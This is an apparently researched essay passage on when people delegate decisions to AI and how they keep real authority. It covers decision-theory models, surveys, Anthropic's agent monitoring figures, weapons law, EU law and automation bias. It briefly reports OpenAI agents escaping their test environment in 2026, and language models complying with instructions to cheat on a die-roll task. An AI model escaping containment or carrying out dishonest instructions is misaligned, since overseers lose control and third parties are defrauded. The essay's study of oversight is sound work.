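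One of their main reasons for giving up formal authority applies poorly to machines. An employee who expects the boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so a firm may gain by promising not to interfere. An AI system doesn't get discouraged, and it searches for as long as somebody pays for the computing. A firm therefore has less to lose by keeping the right to decide. But in their model, a manager who gives up that right has less reason to stay informed, so she loses real authority as well.

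An uninformed person can keep some control by demanding evidence that she can check. Aghion and Tirole call this hard information, as opposed to a mere suggestion. A manager who couldn't have found a good project herself can still refuse to sign until her subordinate proves that his isn't disastrous. Similarly, the proof checker Lean lets people accept a mathematical proof they can't follow, but few business decisions come with evidence that good.

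A manager can also let the subordinate act and step in afterwards to correct mistakes, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. Stepping in makes sense only when the mistake costs more than the intervention. If cancelling an order costs €500, the manager should let a €300 mistake stand. If nobody can undo the action, her right to step in is useless.

### When delegation pays

A simple model shows how to weigh a system's greater precision against a tendency to want or believe the wrong thing. A restaurant owner orders fish every morning. Her loss is the square of the number of kilograms by which the order is wrong, so an error of 4 kg is 16 times as bad as an error of 1 kg. If an order is wrong by a constant bias $b$ plus a random error $\varepsilon$ with an average of zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss is

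$$E\big[(b+\varepsilon)^2\big] = b^2 + \sigma^2$$

The owner has no bias, but her random errors have a variance of 9, so she is typically wrong by about 3 kg. An AI system's errors have a variance of only 1, but it orders 2 kg too much on average, perhaps because the fish wholesaler supplied the system.

| Who orders | Variance | Bias | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| System | 1 | 2 | 5 |
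| System with no random error | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| System with a larger bias | 1 | 3 | 10 |

With a bias of 2, the owner should delegate, since the loss is 5 if she does and 9 if she keeps the task. Perfect precision would still leave a loss of 4, so improving the system's ability can't remove the loss from its bias. With a bias of 3, delegating gives a loss of 10, and she should keep the task. The two choices give the same loss at a bias of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8.

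These figures assume that she either hands over the order completely or ignores the system. If she knows that it orders 2 kg too much, she can subtract 2 and lose only 1. If she knows the size of the bias but not its direction, she can combine the two estimates, weighting the system's at 64% and her own at 36%. This reduces the loss to 3.2, as long as their random errors are unrelated. With a bias of 3 and about equal weights, the loss is 4.7, so even a system that shouldn't place the order can help her improve her estimate. But she has to keep making her own estimate, which takes up some of the time that delegation would have saved.

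### Accuracy, alignment and reach

People deciding whether to delegate rarely know the system's bias, and a more capable system may have options they lack. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) allow for both and compare a person and an agent on three factors: accuracy (how good the agent's beliefs are), alignment (how closely its values match the person's) and reach (which actions and problems are open to it).

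They first ask when a person should be willing to delegate any decision to an agent. If the two share the same values, she must trust the agent totally, which means that whenever she learns it expects a gamble to pay at least some amount, she comes to expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. Once she knew the agent's beliefs and values, the two of them would have to agree on which of any two actions was better. If they disagreed about even one pair, they could be offered a choice between those two actions, and she would then do better to choose for herself.

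Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, Alice may open a box that contains −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability. She always opens it, because the average is $2. Bob can first look into another box and rule out one of the three amounts. But his interests differ from hers, because an open box is worth either $4 more or $3 less to him than to her, with equal probability.

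If Bob had Alice's values, delegating to him would earn her $2.33 on average, so his extra information is worth 33 cents. With his actual values she gets $1.92, because he sometimes leaves a good box closed when opening it is worth less to him. His different values cost her 42 cents, more than his information is worth, so she should keep the decision. If their values differed slightly less, or his information were better, she should delegate even though they would still want different things.

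Reach can matter more than either. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same information and values, but she can use only three boxes and he can use five. If both play sensibly, she earns an average of 67 cents a game and he earns $1.90, so she would gain by delegating to him even if he charged her a dollar a game. Herrmann and colleagues add that reach can make delegation worse if it includes options far worse than any she has. An AI system's reach depends largely on the access people grant it, so reach is the factor they control most directly.

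People can have good reason to delegate some tasks to an imperfectly aligned system, but not everything. The proof for the general case assumes an agent with consistent beliefs and preferences, and Herrmann and colleagues admit that AI systems may not have them. They think this makes general delegation harder to justify, which seems right, because a system's preferences are harder to learn if its choices depend on how a question is worded.

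### What the two models leave out

Both models compare averages, and someone has to estimate those averages from experience. A trial is unlikely to reveal a rare disaster. Suppose the system that orders fish has a hidden fault that causes a loss of 1,000,000 once in 100,000 decisions. This raises its expected loss from 5 to 15, so the owner shouldn't delegate. But in a trial of 1,000 decisions, there is a 99% chance that the fault never appears. The formulas would give the right answer if she knew the fault's probability, but she can't learn it from the trial. Herrmann and colleagues recognise that trial and error becomes a poorer guide as the stakes rise.

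The models also treat each decision separately, although copies of a system make the same mistakes everywhere. If 1,000 restaurant owners order for themselves, their errors mostly cancel out, and the total is typically wrong by about 95 kg. If they all use the system with a bias of 2 kg, each restaurant does better, but together they order about 2,000 kg too much. An excess that large could raise the price of fish for everyone, and none of the calculations include that cost.

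The owner may also get worse at ordering once she stops doing it. If her variance rose from 9 to 16, taking the task back would lead to larger errors than it would have at the start, even if the system had become less reliable. The models leave out who is responsible for a bad order and whether someone might want to make a decision herself for its own sake.

### Drexler's case for services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people could build AI with superhuman ability in every field without creating a general agent with open-ended aims. He describes AI as a collection of services, each doing a limited job with limited time and resources. A translation service, for example, takes a text, returns a translation and stops. It could translate better than any human without needing plans for the wider world.

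Larger jobs would combine several services. One could propose designs for a bridge, others could test them in simulation and estimate the cost, and people would choose the design. Drexler applies this to AI research too, where some services could develop new ones, so research could become automatic without a single machine that rewrites itself. He accepts that people could also build agents with open-ended goals, and that these could be dangerous, but he claims that high ability doesn't require such agents.

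Critics reply that agents are more useful, so people will build them anyway. Gwern had already made this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), against earlier proposals to build AI only as a tool. He argues that a person who has to carry out every recommendation slows the system down. Agents should also become more capable, because they can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and how to use their computing time.

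Drexler's critics were right that companies would build agents, as OpenAI did for its Navier–Stokes run. The agents in that run had one task and stopped after a few days, so they were closer to Drexler's services than to a machine with aims of its own. But the boundary between the two is less secure than he hoped. The OpenAI agents that got out of their test environment in 2026 also had a limited task, and a developer can turn a service into an agent with a short program that feeds each answer back in as the next request. Drexler is right that ability and authority can be separated, but keeping them apart takes continued effort from people who would often profit from combining them and who sometimes face pressure from competitors to do so.

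### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further and argued that people should not delegate certain tasks to computers, however well computers could do them. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automatic therapy.

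In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that some tasks should not be given to computers. People learn what matters in life by having bodies, growing up in families and depending on each other. A computer has none of this history, so he thought its intelligence would always be alien to human problems. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". He also thought it was wrong in itself to replace people in work that depends on respect, understanding or love, such as a therapist's or a judge's. He feared that officials would use large programs that nobody understood to avoid responsibility, and that some uses of computers would have side effects that people could neither foresee nor reverse.

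The objection that computers lack wisdom is about their abilities, and his "now" allows that better computers might have it. Today's language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing about human lives, although they haven't lived one. His fear about responsibility applies to any system whose users have only formal authority. A judge who signs a sentence she can't assess is approving it without applying human judgement. But the remedy might be to give her more time or better evidence rather than to ban the computer.

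The claim about respect is the only one that better technology can't address. The best reply is that refusing a better machine also harms people. Suppose human judges would decide 100 of 1,000 cases wrongly and a computer only 60. Insisting on human judges then means 40 more wrong decisions, and the people harmed by them never agreed to this. Someone who can't afford a therapist has a similar complaint if a program could have helped her. Human officials can also be careless or cruel, so keeping a person in the job doesn't guarantee respect.

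This reply works well for tasks that people value only for the result. A patient who needs a blood test wants the right answer, whatever provides it. The reply works less well where people also want a human to do the task. A convicted man may reasonably want a human judge who could imagine being in his place and who has to defend the decision in public. He also can't choose another court, whereas an adult can usually choose to talk to a program instead of a therapist. Weizenbaum's objection is therefore much stronger for judges than for therapists, provided the program's users know it is a program and could see a human instead.

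## What people hand over and what they keep

Many people seem to share Weizenbaum's reluctance to let a computer act as a therapist. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want AI to do, and emotional support came last. But the agents were imaginary, and people may behave differently with real ones. Governments have also restricted who or what may make certain decisions, whatever individuals prefer.

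### What people say they would delegate

The survey ran from April to July 2026 and covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person read about one randomly chosen task from each area and imagined an AI system that could do it completely. They then chose how much of the task the system should do, from none (scored 0) to all (scored 4).

| Area of life | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
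| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

In a quarter of the answers about communication, people wanted complete automation. For mental health, only 10% did, and 32% wanted no AI at all. People disagreed in ways the averages don't show, most obviously about money, where 17% wanted AI to do everything and 19% wanted it to do nothing.

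Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each of several factors related to these answers when the others stayed the same. Trust in the agent mattered most. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 points more automation. People who had already used AI for a task wanted 0.16 points more automation, and those who expected to save money also wanted slightly more. People who feared that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less. Privacy made no measurable difference once the other factors were accounted for, although people worried about it a good deal, especially in mental health and finance.

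Trust could explain a large part of the ranking. People trusted AI 0.83 points more with travel than with mental health, which at 0.47 per point would account for about 0.4 of the 0.9-point gap between the two. This estimate is rough because the relation between trust and automation may differ between areas. The survey also can't show whether people trust an agent because they have used it or used it because they already trusted it.

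The people who wanted at least some AI involvement also described in their own words how it should work. One wanted the system to act "autonomously" but wanted "to approve and review major changes". Another wanted it to find appointment times but ask before confirming one. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and people keep the final decision.

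However, only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say. Far more asked for help or collaboration (66%) or for the AI to do the task itself (48%), and some asked for both. Many people may have assumed they would decide, since somebody who asks for a list of flights presumably expects to choose one. The ratings support the conclusion better, because people trusted a human and an AI working together more than an AI alone. The survey doesn't show how many people would insist on approving each action if that meant answering twenty messages a day.

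The sample was also unusual in that all the respondents had used AI before and nearly nine in ten considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. People with less experience might want to delegate less.

The best comparison for paid work is an earlier survey, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), which covered 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Its five-step Human Agency Scale runs from tasks AI can do alone, through equal partnership, to tasks that can't succeed without a person. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered technically necessary.

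The two groups were answering slightly different questions. An expert can be right that a task no longer needs a person, while a worker still wants to do it because she enjoys it or it pays her rent. She may also know about difficulties the expert has overlooked, such as a customer who always leaves something out of his order. Shao and colleagues use the term "Red Light" zone for tasks that AI can do but workers don't want automated. Better models since 2025 have probably moved more tasks into this zone, since a new model can add to what AI can do without changing what workers want.

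### How much autonomy people give Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports, has the most detailed public data on what people delegate to AI. The first report, in February 2025, divided conversations with Claude into automation, where Claude does the task directly, and augmentation, where it works with the user. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) puts the split at 43% automation and 57% augmentation. A year later, augmentation still made up 53% of conversations on Claude's website, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

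Chat is only part of how people use Claude. Companies can also connect Claude to their own software, and in September 2025 Anthropic classed 77% of that business use as automation. Users have also moved long tasks to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. The percentages for chat can therefore stay almost the same even if people delegate more by switching to another product.

In the latest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) therefore rates how much each session leaves Claude to decide, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more in Claude Code for the same kind of task. For example, the median chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code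 session took a single instruction.

Claude Code users choose Anthropic's strongest models more often, but that isn't the main reason for the gap, which was still 0.26 points among sessions that used the same mid-sized model, Sonnet. Part of the gap may come from the product, which makes it easy to hand over a whole job, and part from the kind of person who uses a programming tool to write a blog post.

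These data also show that people can hand over a whole task while leaving AI few decisions about how to do it. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, 70% of those who described how AI should translate wanted it to carry out the task itself. Yet translation has one of the lowest autonomy scores in Anthropic's data, because the original text determines most of the result. Someone who asks for a website leaves Claude many more decisions, since thousands of different websites would be acceptable.

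The sessions can't show who kept the authority. A user who gives one instruction for a blog post would get the same rating whether she read every line before publishing it or published it unread. The ratings also come from an AI classifier and cover only people who chose to use Claude.

Anthropic also linked about 9,700 people's usage to their survey answers. Those who delegated the most were also the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and sense of meaning. They reported learning as much as other users, though people are poor judges of whether their own skills are fading. More than half of all respondents hoped to work with AI on things that matter to them, and slightly over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. This is close to what the American survey found, although the users with the most automated sessions clearly delegate more than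 that.

### Anthropic's 26% figure

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The number comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and its meaning depends on a scale Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the relevant levels of that scale.

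| Level | Who does the work | Share at Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 | AI does large portions under close human direction | at least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt, and a human supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without a human | none |

The 64% follows from Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. "Leads" is a strong word for AL4, because a person who leads a research project usually helps choose the question, whereas at AL4 a human sets the task and supervises the work. "Carries out under supervision" would be more accurate, though that is still far more than Claude did in February.

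Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal records such as messages on Slack. A model could overrate another model's contribution, particularly if agents wrote some of the records of their own work. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that no standard method exists. Independent researchers could check the 26% figure by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings. Even if the figure is too high or too low, the rise since February is probably real, unless the models' ratings of Claude also became more generous in those six months.

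METR spent eleven weeks in the autumn investigating AI research at Anthropic. It concluded that human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from using AI as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". These findings support the general picture, but outsiders can't fully check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

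About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and they made over a billion decisions that month. Supervision at this scale is mostly automatic. A monitoring program checked each action before the agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21,000 in total. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. BusinessToday reports that this system flags one or two records per thousand, so human reviewers see about one in every one or two million. Employees also see agents' work when they use it, so this review isn't the only human check.

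That second check has limits too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the agents that individual employees direct were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything these agents wrote would take even a non-technical employee half the working week. Yet the agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer, according to BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Anthropic's staff have handed over a lot of work but kept many of the decisions. Waiting for those decisions now limits how much the agents get done, which gives the company a reason to hand over more decisions.

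### Why people reject or follow an algorithm's advice

Psychologists studied how people respond to machine advice long before language models. *Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), is the classic study of distrust. In most of its experiments, participants and a statistical model both predicted how well business students would do, using facts from the students' applications. Some participants first saw how the model's predictions had turned out. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Most people who hadn't seen the model make mistakes chose the model, but in the first experiment only about a quarter of those who had seen its mistakes did so, even though it was more accurate than they were.

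The same researchers later reported a simple remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). About 47% of participants chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about 70% when they could adjust each forecast by up to two points on a 100-point scale. Such small adjustments hardly affect the result, so the participants gained very little real authority. A company could win acceptance for a system in the same way, by letting people make changes that have almost no effect.

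Other experiments showed the opposite of aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, had people make an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise it. The weight they put on the advice is

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If someone first guesses 60 kg, is advised that the answer is 80 kg and settles on 70 kg, the weight $w$ they gave the advice is 0.5. In one experiment, people gave identical advice a weight of about 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. National security professionals gave algorithms' advice less weight than ordinary participants did, which made their estimates less accurate.

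These results are more compatible than their titles suggest, because Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm make mistakes and were comparing it with their own judgement, whereas Logg's mostly had no feedback and were comparing it with the judgement of strangers. The type of task matters too. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies and concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't require attention to the individual, and otherwise tend to prefer a person. That would explain why travel came near the top of the American survey and emotional support at the bottom. It also suggests people may become willing to delegate far more to systems they see as both capable and attentive to them personally, which is how companies already try to present their assistants.

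People who accept advice still carry out the action themselves. In a newer experiment, cited by Wheeler and colleagues, 248 people instead used a language-model agent to do everyday jobs such as booking flights and making payments. How much they trusted the agent, and how well they performed with it, depended on the quality of its plan and how much they took part in carrying it out.

### How delegation changes honesty

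People may also delegate a task because they would rather not do it themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the basic task, participants saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. If the payment is proportional to the number reported, someone who always reports a six earns 71% more on average than an honest person, because fair rolls average 3.5.

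Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others let a machine do the reporting and chose how to instruct it.

| How the participant reported | Honest participants (approximate) |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number the die could show | 75% |
| By choosing examples for the machine to learn from | 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

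Many more people turned a dial towards profit than openly told the machine to lie with a rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6", probably because the dial got them the same lie without their having to state it. The effect also appeared when participants could choose whether to delegate.

The dial probably makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. An experimenter who offers "maximise profit" as a setting seems to approve of it, and some participants may have thought using it was part of the game. But people have the same excuse when they use real software. A landlord, for example, can tell a pricing program to maximise revenue without asking how it will do that.

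In further studies, participants wrote instructions in plain language for a human or for a language model. They didn't consistently ask machines to cheat more often than they asked people. But when the instructions called for complete dishonesty, roughly 25% to 40% of the human agents complied, compared with about 60% to over 90% of the language models, depending on the model and the task. Warnings in the instructions reduced the models' cheating, and an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating worked best, but usually some remained. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may refuse more often.

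An employee's right to refuse is a safeguard that nobody has to design. Suppose a fraud needs the cooperation of three clerks, each of whom has a 35% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the fraud goes ahead about 4% of the time. With three AI agents that each comply 80% of the time, it goes ahead about 51% of the time, or up to 80% if they are copies of one model and all react alike. A firm that replaces the clerks with these agents loses most of that protection, even if the agents process honest invoices more accurately.

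### Nuclear and autonomous weapons

Some decisions affect so many people that governments have tried to set limits on delegating them. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is a political statement rather than a treaty, and it does not define control or provide a way for either country to check on the other.

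It therefore concerns formal authority. A president could decide personally whether to launch and still depend entirely on an AI system for warning of incoming missiles. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. The error occurred while the system was gathering information, before anyone had to decide whether to launch. The United States, Britain and France had used stronger wording in 2022, when they promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The word "informing" brings their promise closer to covering real authority, although nobody outside these governments can verify that promise either.

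Governments agree less about other weapons. They have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The draft text describes these roughly as weapons that can select and attack a target without a human taking part in either step. An expert group had to work out elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. Turning such elements into a treaty would take further negotiation and then ratification. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, though a large majority of countries want one. In a United Nations committee vote in November 2025, 156 countries supported a resolution that called for the talks to be completed, but the United States and Russia were among the five that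 voted against it.

The draft would keep "context-appropriate" human judgement and control over the use of force, partly by limiting a weapon's targets and where and how long it may operate. These limits are a fairly good test of whether people have real authority, because an inspector could in principle compare them with what the weapon can do. By contrast, American military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and gives commanders wide discretion to decide what is appropriate. It doesn't require a person to approve each target.

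A stricter rule, under which a person approves every shot, would be easier to state but would ban some weapons that few people object to. A missile that flies at 700 metres a second and comes into view 14 kilometres from a ship arrives in 20 seconds. Since around 1980, navies have used guns that can fire at such missiles automatically. The officer makes the human decision beforehand, when she switches the gun to automatic, and how much control she has depends on what else might fly past.

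### Decisions about people in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or a job would usually qualify. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the result and demand that a human step in.

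The word "solely" could have made the article easy to evade, because a bank could have had an employee sign whatever the computer recommended. European data protection authorities said in guidance that a token signature doesn't count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the score to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had assessed her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision.

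The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank kept formal authority but gave most of the real authority to the score, so the judges applied the law to the score. They didn't say how strongly a bank must draw on the score for the rule to apply. The rule probably wouldn't cover a bank that departed from the score in one case in three, and probably would cover one that did so in one case in a thousand, but future courts will have to decide the cases in between. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 so that firms could use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

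Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice if she is relying on it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to make the decision, but in most uses of systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

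Most of these requirements aim to make real authority possible, since a person can't overrule a system she doesn't understand or can't switch off. They don't test whether she ever uses that power, and an overseer who approves 10,000 recommendations in a row may be reading them carefully or not at all. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. As of December 2026, people in Europe can therefore rely on Article 22 but not yet on Article 14.

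### California's rule on firing

A California law of September 2026 restricts firing decisions that an employer leaves to AI alone. Such a rule makes sense for firing because the worker usually can't choose a different decision-maker. Also, a system that measures only her output may have no record that she was slow because she was training a colleague.

A rule of this kind requires a person to take some part in the decision. If it requires nothing more, it tests only formal authority, and a manager who dismisses everyone on the software's list could comply. An earlier California bill, Senate Bill 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, was stricter. It would have covered employers who relied mainly or entirely on a system's output. Before the firm could fire anyone, a human reviewer would have had to gather other relevant information, such as personnel files or colleagues'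 accounts, which could give a manager grounds to disagree with the software.

California's privacy regulations already contain a similar test, which businesses must comply with from January 2027. The rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making in matters such as hiring and dismissal. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer whose managers have that authority but only a minute for each case would have trouble showing that they had reviewed the output and other relevant information.

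## Whether delegation remains a choice

A rule that gives managers the time and authority to overrule software works only if people can still withhold decisions from machines. Many people are reassured by the idea that a machine, however clever, can do only what people let it do. That is close to a truism if "let" means "make possible", because an AI system can't use an account or a network that is closed to it. But if "let" means "decide to permit", the claim holds only when people know what the system is doing, can stop it in time, and can refuse without losing too much.

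### Wiener's argument about speed

Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by switching off the power at the right moments. But Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that if a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the patient's muscles work but he falls over because he can't feel the position of his legs.

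The machine doesn't need to be more intelligent than its operators. Wiener thought the brain was far better than any machine at the higher levels of logic, and noted that the draughts programs of his day were clumsy at finishing a game. But after 10 to 20 hours of training, they beat the people who had programmed them. On 1 August 2012, faulty software with no intelligence at all sent out unwanted orders for about 45 minutes at the American trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million.

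Suppose a system takes $r$ actions a second, each action can do at most $c$ of damage, and people need $t$ seconds to notice a fault and stop the system. The damage before they stop it is then at most

$$L = r\,c\,t$$

In August 2026, the agents on Anthropic's main internal platform made about 370 decisions a second. At that rate, they would make about 220,000 more if the staff took ten minutes to notice a problem and stop everything. Only the company's monitoring program could intervene sooner.

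The best reply to Wiener is that people can choose $r$ and $c$ even if they can't reduce $t$. If a bank allows a firm's AI system 20 payments a day of less than €1,000 each, and a clerk checks the account every morning, a fault costs less than €20,000 however fast the system computes. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. People lose control because of speed mainly where they have accepted actions that are both fast and irreversible. Sometimes they have a good reason, as with naval guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles.

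Limits on speed don't solve all of Wiener's problem. In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles because he didn't stop production six months earlier. He had time to act but apparently wasn't watching his stock. Wiener concluded that people who can't interfere effectively with a machine must make sure its purpose is what they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

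### What happened to code review

People may have time to check some of a machine's work but not all of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the product.

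| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer, per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a human reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

AI caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and estimated AI's effect at about 1.5 times. They can't determine the exact size because the developers chose when to start using the tools. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

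For every 1,000 pull requests before the target, the company produced about 3,100 afterwards, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The number with a written human comment rose from 390 to about 650, so people did more checking than before. But the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold, from 110 to roughly 990. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

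None of this showed up in the company's metric, the number of merged pull requests, because each one counts the same whether or not anyone has read it. Quality didn't obviously suffer. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues point out that such measures miss security incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI, so other firms may have moved more slowly.

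A firm that skips a check may be acting quite sensibly. If a change has a fault with probability $p$, a reviewer catches a fault with probability $q$, the fault would cost $L$ and the review costs $k$, checking pays when

$$p\,q\,L > k$$

Suppose a firm pays €40 to review a change, a fault costs it €2,000 and reviewers catch half of all faults. Reviewing every change saves money if more than 4% of changes are faulty. If a better model lowers that share to 2%, reviewing every change costs more than it saves. The firm would then stop checking because the model had improved, and it could be slow to notice if the model got worse or if one rare fault would cost far more than €2,000.

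Reading a random sample is a quick but partial remedy. If 2% of changes are faulty and reviewers recognise every fault they see, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one. Like the restaurant owner's trial, though, it would probably miss a very rare fault. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. Giving up human review would then at least be a decision, whereas otherwise it can happen just because the queue is too long.

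### Automation bias and Green's criticism

Reviewers who do check a machine's output may still defer to it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), students did a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had the same instruments but no aid.

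Experience only partly protects specialists from being misled by a machine's wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. The study shows that a specialist who can read an X-ray may misread it after seeing a machine's suggestion. It doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals, because the researchers planted the wrong suggestions.

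Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks this undermines regulation that relies on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or recommend such oversight. He argues that people mostly can't provide it, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the policies give officials an excuse to adopt algorithms they should have rejected, while the front-line employees who were supposed to catch the errors are blamed for them.

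Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal before the agency used the algorithm. This seems better than merely requiring human oversight, though it is slower and depends on agencies testing their own arrangements honestly.

An agency could run such a test simply, by slipping 100 recommendations it knows to be wrong into the normal queue and counting how many the overseers reject. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If the overseers caught only 30 of the 100, the agency would have evidence that human review misses most errors of that kind. A good result may not last, because overseers may get out of practice as the system improves and they see fewer real errors.

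### How sensible decisions could add up

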